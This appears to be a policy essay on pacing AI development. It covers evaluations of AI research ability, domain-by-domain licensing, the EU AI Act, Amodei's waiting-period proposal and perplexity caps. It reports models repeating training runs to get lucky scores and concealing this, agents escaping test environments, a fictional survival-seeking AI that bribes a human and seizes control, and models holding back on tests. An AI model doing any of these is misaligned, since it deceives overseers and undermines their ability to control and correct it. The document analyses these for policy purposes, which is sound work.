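Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested how well models choose experiments and interpret the results. They wrote eight open-ended problems in areas such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The model described each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent ran it and reported back, so the model's own programming skill didn't count. Human experts worked in the same way with the same coding agent. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip. The main measure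 was

compute multiplier = expert's computing time ÷ model's computing time, for the same result

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared each model with the best human attempt on each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, has doubled only about every 15 months.

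These problems are easier to score than most real research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, though with so few problems that could be chance. They also checked 540 of the models' submissions and found no component that wasn't already in the literature. They found none in the experts' submissions either, so the problems may not have required invention.

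Epoch AI, a research group, got a much less impressive result when it asked models directly for an invention. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes giving GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips, with no internet access, to devise a new training technique. Their techniques were compared with one from a recent paper by human researchers, which neither model had seen. Sol's technique achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after an adjustment for slower training. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

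Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until their scores improved by luck, and disclosed little or nothing of this in their write-ups. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all the research such a system does.

The two findings are compatible. Opus 5.5 is newer than the models Epoch tested, and TasteVal gave it a defined problem with a clear score. The human standards also differ, since Jaffe and Sherburn used the best of a few attempts and Epoch used a publishable success. Most researchers given the same 3,000 hours would probably fall well short of that too. A company choosing its own test could therefore show that its model was better or worse than people.

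Deciding which problems are worth solving, the part of research that neither study measured, is even harder to score. Anthropic built a test from experienced safety researchers' preferences between pairs of research proposals, and estimates that human researchers agree with its answers 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

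Better measurement wouldn't settle whether to grant autonomy. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate into an existing forecasting model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that progress on their small problems carries over to frontier research. But a narrow-first strategy is meant to delay general AI until people can control it, and a system that excelled at AI research would shorten that delay. This is why some company heads now want to slow the use of AI to build AI. A complete ban would also hinder research on controlling AI, because that is AI research too.

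### General systems with narrow labels

If narrow systems get more freedom than general ones, companies have a reason to call their systems narrow. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) explores this in one of several stories about how AI could kill nearly everyone. Critch and Tsimerman wrote the stories for people who ask how this could happen and don't present them as inevitable.

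In this story, companies begin selling AGI in late 2026. The public insists that AGI may not do anything that affects people without their consent, while narrow systems may drive cars and post on social media unsupervised. Some companies secretly use AGI for these jobs, making sure it never looks superhuman in too many fields at once. Others build facilities where AGI runs whole businesses by giving instructions to human employees, who carry them out as "a kind of physically embodied rubber stamp".

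Then a supposedly narrow social media system, which has picked up a desire to survive from imitating people, decides it needs wider abilities. It uses a robot to bribe and intimidate an employee into copying an AGI for it. The two systems seize the internet, a war kills much of humanity, and the AI later exterminates the survivors.

The story's ending is poor evidence that narrow AI would seek power, because a system that can write to a robotics company, plan a bribe and think about threats to its own survival is already general, even if its owner calls it narrow. The earlier steps are more plausible because they require only ordinary commercial behaviour. Makers of general chatbots can already avoid medical device law by saying that they don't intend their products for diagnosis. An authority would therefore have to classify a system by testing what it can do, and find out which model it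 runs on. A rule that some systems evade might still have some effect, since the disguised systems in the story have to hold back some of their abilities to avoid detection.

### Which domains to open, and in what order

An authority has to decide whether it wants superhuman performance in a domain before it asks whether a system achieves it. The table compares five domains. Its entries are judgements about the worst plausible outcome rather than the likely one.

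| Domain | Worst plausible harm | Whether people can reverse it | Whether success speeds up general AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | Wasted research, and some help for people designing harmful proteins | Mostly, but not once someone has used the help | Hardly |
| Driving | One fault kills people in many cities | Not the deaths, but the company can stop the fleet | Slightly |
| Hacking | Hospitals or power grids stop working | Partly, since owners can restore systems but not stolen secrets | Yes, if thieves copy a leading model |
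| Persuasion | Mass fraud, or a swung election | Opinions drift back, but the election result stands | Indirectly, if it weakens oversight |
| AI research | People lose control of a general system | Perhaps not at all | Directly |

Protein structure prediction could be deployed first, and it hardly needs to be tested against human performance. Driving could follow, with the caps and lists of essential tasks that Waymo's record suggests. In both domains, a system that gets better at its job mostly does more good.

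Hacking systems should not be available to the public, though an authority could let one look for flaws in a network whose owner has agreed. The authority would have to enforce this mainly by controlling access, because when Moonshot tried to remove the hacking ability from Kimi, most of it remained. Persuasion systems could be allowed for people who ask for them, but not for campaigns that approach strangers. The case for waiting is weaker for persuasion than for hacking because the measured effects mostly fade, but an authority can't rerun an election that was held before they faded.

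AI research should be the last domain opened to superhuman AI. AI should be allowed to do this research alone only when people can control the resulting systems, which is much the same condition as for releasing general AI. Allowing it earlier would undermine the reason for opening the other domains in sequence.

AI research is also the hardest domain to keep closed, because it consists largely of programming, mathematics and data analysis, which an authority would have good reasons to open. A licence for programming agents would cover much of AI research unless it excluded that use by name. TasteVal suggests that a rule could let agents run experiments but require people to choose them, since its human experts chose every experiment and left the programming to an agent. The experts' attempts cost an average of $9,123 each, compared with $282 for Opus 5.5, so a company that obeyed the rule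 would have to pay the difference.

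## Competition, cost and law

If specialised systems were always better value than general ones, nobody would have to enforce a rule that narrow AI be deployed first. Goldfeder and colleagues expect something like this. They compare markets to natural selection, because customers drop models that are too costly or unreliable and keep those that suit the job. But wherever general systems are cheaper or better, companies have a reason to deploy them without waiting for narrow ones.

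### Where specialists still lead

Specialised programs have long handled protein design. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described general models that design proteins by reasoning and writing code. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), GPT-6.2 received the shapes of five target proteins and designed small proteins to bind to them. Specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which designs to test. Of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory, 35 (10.9%) bound their targets. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, reported 19%.

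The two rates come from partly different sets of targets. This matters a lot because one target accounted for 18 of the 35 successes and another for only one, according to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026). The first three rows below show computer tests, and the last shows the laboratory result.

| Task | General model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Building a protein around a fixed fragment | 43.7% (unreleased OpenAI model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
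| Designing a protein with a chosen overall fold | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Fitting a small molecule into a protein | 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |
| Designing a protein that binds its target | 10.9% (GPT-6.2 with specialised help) | 19% (RFdiffusion) |

GPT-6.2 itself scored slightly below RFdiffusion on the first task. The general models were also weak at predicting a protein's shape from its sequence, the task AlphaFold was built for, and they may have memorised some of the test answers. OpenAI built a specialised protein model, GPT-4b micro, in 2025. That year, its *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* warned that computer tests of such models are often of limited value, because better scores may not make a model more useful. The specialist leads in the last row of the table, which deserves the most weight by that standard.

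General models have caught up more clearly in work that is mainly reading and writing. In 2023 Bloomberg released BloombergGPT, a language model trained heavily on financial documents. It scored about 43% on a test of questions about company reports, and GPT-4 soon scored about 76%.

Something similar has happened in medicine. In *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (2025), Krithik Vishwanath and colleagues gave 1,000 test items to three general models and to two products made for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The general models consistently did better, and GPT-5 did best. Some of the items came from a benchmark that OpenAI created, which may have favoured GPT-5. The clinical products also use language models, so the study provides little evidence about systems like IDx-DR that learned only one task.

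Adapting a general model to a field can still improve its performance there. On BixBench, a test of biological data analysis, OpenAI's life-science model GPT-Rosalind scored 75.1%, compared with 73.2% for the general GPT-5.4. The next general release may close that small gap.

A general model can also use specialised programs as tools, as GPT-6.2 did, so improving those programs makes the general model more useful. Under a narrow-first rule, the laboratory would keep its specialised programs but lose the model that coordinates them.

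### Why one model for many jobs is cheaper

A company trains a general model once and can sell it for thousands of jobs. Let *F* be the cost of training it, *n* the number of jobs it does, and *a* the cost of adapting it to one of them. A specialist for that job would cost *f* to build. People use the system *q* times, and each use of the general model costs *d* more because the model is larger. The general model is cheaper for that job when

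*F*/*n* + *a* + *qd* < *f*

Suppose a general model costs $1 billion to train and does 1,000 jobs, so each job's share is $1 million. Adapting it to a job costs another $500,000, while building a specialist costs $5 million, but each use of the general model costs one cent more. The general model is then cheaper for any job done fewer than 350 million times. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why specialists make sense for the few tasks done most often, while general models are cheaper for the many less common ones. Belova and colleagues argue that running models now uses more energy than training them, which strengthens the case for specialists in very common tasks but has little effect on the case for them elsewhere.

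The law can change *n*, the number of jobs that share a general model's training cost. If regulators allowed the same general model to do only 100 jobs, each job would have to cover $10 million of that cost, and the specialist would always be cheaper. Licensing by domain could therefore favour specialists at first and stop favouring them as regulators opened more domains. In practice it would favour them less, because a company could still sell the general model for supervised work in domains where it had no licence.

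The formula also explains the pressure Aguirre expects on a company that has already built a general model. The company can't recover *F*, so it gains by selling the model for any job where the revenue covers the cost of adapting and running it.

### What a company or country gives up

A company that avoided general AI would lose sales and also develop its own AI more slowly. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports a finding by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. At that rate, a laboratory that refused such help would need almost two years to match one year of a rival's progress.

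Governments also worry about security. Altman and Brockman write that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Michael Parekh's newsletter reports his estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If that is right, the United States could lose its lead within a year by stopping alone.

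A country can maintain domain-by-domain licensing on its own much more easily than a ban on building general AI. When California took Waymo off its freeways, residents lost some convenient rides, but no foreign company gained a military advantage. A state that forbids AI to prescribe drugs may hurt its own patients, but it can see the harm and lift the ban, and its researchers can keep building better models in the meantime. A country that banned building general AI would forgo the benefits, while a rival that kept building could still put everyone in danger.

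Licences for driving or medicine could survive without a treaty, although companies would lobby to loosen them. A narrow-first strategy would probably be harder to sustain, because the leading countries would have to agree to it and each would need some way to check that the others were complying.

### How Europe stopped sorting by use alone

The European Union tried to regulate AI according to its use. The Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 banned a few practices, such as social scoring by governments, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" uses, including hiring, credit scoring and border control. A system's category depended on its intended purpose, as stated in the maker's instructions and advertising. The draft had no rules for general models.

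Governments noticed the gap within months. In November 2021 the Council, which represents the member states, circulated a draft stating that selling a general system would not by itself bring it under the Act. In December 2022, days after ChatGPT appeared, the Council instead proposed extending some of the high-risk requirements to general systems. But a maker could avoid these requirements by excluding every high-risk use in its instructions, unless it had good reason to expect misuse.

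In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed duties for makers of foundation models, regardless of how the models were used. A model with many uses can't be classified by a single purpose. If all the duties fell on a company that turned such a model into a hiring tool, that company would be responsible for training data it had never seen and could not change. Some dangers, such as help with hacking or weapons, also exist before anyone has chosen a use for the model.

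France, Germany and Italy objected in November 2023 that the EU's AI Act should regulate applications of AI and leave the technology itself to codes of conduct. France and Germany also had young companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, that were trying to catch up with American rivals.

The final Act took effect in stages from August 2024. It keeps the list of high-risk uses and adds a chapter on general-purpose models, which it defines by their "significant generality". Makers of these models must document them, give companies that build on them the information needed to do so safely, and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model carries such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

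The Commission has been able to enforce this chapter since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. It can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after agents from both companies escaped their test environments.

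These cases may depend on an exemption in the Act for research, testing and development before a product goes on sale. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the exemption applies to the companies' tests. If they are right, the Act covers general models only once a company sells them, so it does not cover the internal models that worry many of the companies' employees.

### A wait before AI improves AI

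Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes halting AI development as "infeasible and undesirable" and outlines a law that would slow it instead. According to Parekh's newsletter, the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier and would require them to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government or licensed testers could block both releases and training, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies, much as bank supervisors work inside banks. If a model's abilities crossed a set threshold without matching progress in safety, the company could not train or deploy it.

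The most novel part is a waiting period, which he suggests should be 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a much stronger model to help build the next one. It is meant to prevent recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes as AI that designs and develops its own successor without people. The rest of the plan limits general capability, but this part temporarily keeps the newest model out of a single domain, AI research.

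How much the wait would slow a company depends on how much better the new model is, because the company can keep using the old one. If research runs at speed *s*₁ with the old model and *s*₂ with the new one, a wait of *w* days costs

*w* × (1 − *s*₁/*s*₂)

Suppose the old model makes research 1.6 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it twice as fast. A 75-day wait would then set the company back 15 days. If the new model made research eight times as fast, the same wait would set it back 60 days. So the rule causes little delay for ordinary improvements and much more for the sudden jumps it is meant to catch. But the wait ends on schedule whether or not anyone understands the new model by then.

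Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, which would delay it by less than three days in the first example. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) quotes Amodei calling the company's six-week delay in training its next model "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The Straits Times attributes the gap between the 14 days and Amodei's recommendation to pressure from investors. Anthropic had sold shares to the public only weeks before.

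In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz supports much of the proposed law but objects to the strategy behind it. Dario Amodei wants Anthropic to lead so that rivals copy its safety practices. Mowshowitz replies that this also makes rivals race harder toward superintelligence, and that even Anthropic's practices are far from adequate.

### Perplexity as a speed limit

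The limits that OpenAI's leaders propose on how far AI may exceed human ability need a measure. In Stanciuc's *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026), Jakub Pachocki proposes perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability *pᵢ* to the piece of text that actually comes next, then over *N* pieces

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*)

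A model that always gives the right continuation a one in ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower perplexity. The logarithm of the perplexity is called the pretraining loss. Developers measure it after the first stage of training, in which the model learns from text, and before reinforcement learning. Companies would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

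In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, agrees that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after the first stage of training, but objects that a limit on loss would miss everything the model learns in the second. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, first.

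Kaplan also thinks companies could easily cheat by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse but its abilities stay the same. Even honest companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models with the wrong goals. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning exercises and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

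Perplexity is also an odd way to compare AI with people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (2022) that people were worse at the task than even a small version of GPT-3. A limit on perplexity could still slow companies down, but a model's perplexity can't show how far it exceeds human ability at anything else.

Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The last two relate directly to loss of control but are the hardest to measure.

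### What an inspector could check

A rule is easier to keep if outsiders can tell when somebody breaks it. The table lists what an inspector would examine under each kind of rule.

| Rule | What the inspector checks | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on computation | Records of chips and data centres | Developers learn to do more with less |
| Removal of a subject | Training data, then tests that supply the missing facts | General skill fills the gap |
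| Limits by intended use | Instructions and advertising | The maker disclaims a use that it expects |
| Licence by domain | Permissions, records of human approval, and results compared with people's | People approve without looking, or the agent can run code |
| Wait before AI research | Records of which model did which work | Staff label ability research as safety research |
| Limit on perplexity | The half-trained model's score on text it has not seen | The developer worsens the score on purpose |
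| Limit on test scores | The finished model's results | The model recognises the test and holds back |

Computation is the easiest of these to check from outside, because large data centres are hard to hide, but it may be becoming less useful for setting limits. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said most of the Claude models released this year took fewer than 10^26 operations each to train, and often far fewer. Some of them were among the most capable models in the world. Aguirre's cap on training is more than ten times as high, so it would have stopped none of them. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies only above 10^26 operations, so it may miss some of them, depending on how regulators add up successive rounds of training.

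Records of use are more informative than computation, but an inspector can get them only from inside the company. Satellites could not show whether a laboratory had waited 75 days. Embedded evaluators might be able to tell, and the law can require an American company to accept them. But a treaty would be needed for Chinese companies to accept American evaluators or for American companies to accept Chinese ones. An international agreement would therefore probably have to start with computation, although it is a cruder measure.

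Licences by domain have an advantage here because much of the evidence is found outside the laboratory. An inspector can watch vehicles from the roadside or compare a clinic's prescriptions with its patients' outcomes.

### Whether such rules protect the leaders

Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", which means shaping the rules to suit itself. Rules that require audits and evaluators could keep out small rivals that can't afford them. Dave Karpf makes a related objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He points out that Anthropic is winning the race whose pace it wants to set, and doubts that the industry should police itself.

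The usual reply is that the strictest rules would apply only at the frontier, where a company able to pay for the training can also pay for an audit. A waiting period even works against the leader, because rivals can catch up while it waits. But a limit on releases alone could help the leader, because a company with a much stronger internal model could keep using it to improve its products while its rivals had nothing comparable. Amodei's outline addresses this by also covering internal use.

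The objection applies more strongly to licensing by domain. A trial with 900 patients costs a start-up about as much as it costs Google, and the start-up has fewer products to spread the cost over. A public body could reduce large companies' advantage by running the tests itself and charging according to a company's size, or by letting small companies share a set of test cases.

Karpf's question about who should decide remains open. Anthropic set its 14-day wait itself, describes it as an experiment, and could drop it at any time. Enacting Amodei's proposal would take that choice away from the company, so people who distrust him have more reason than most to support it.
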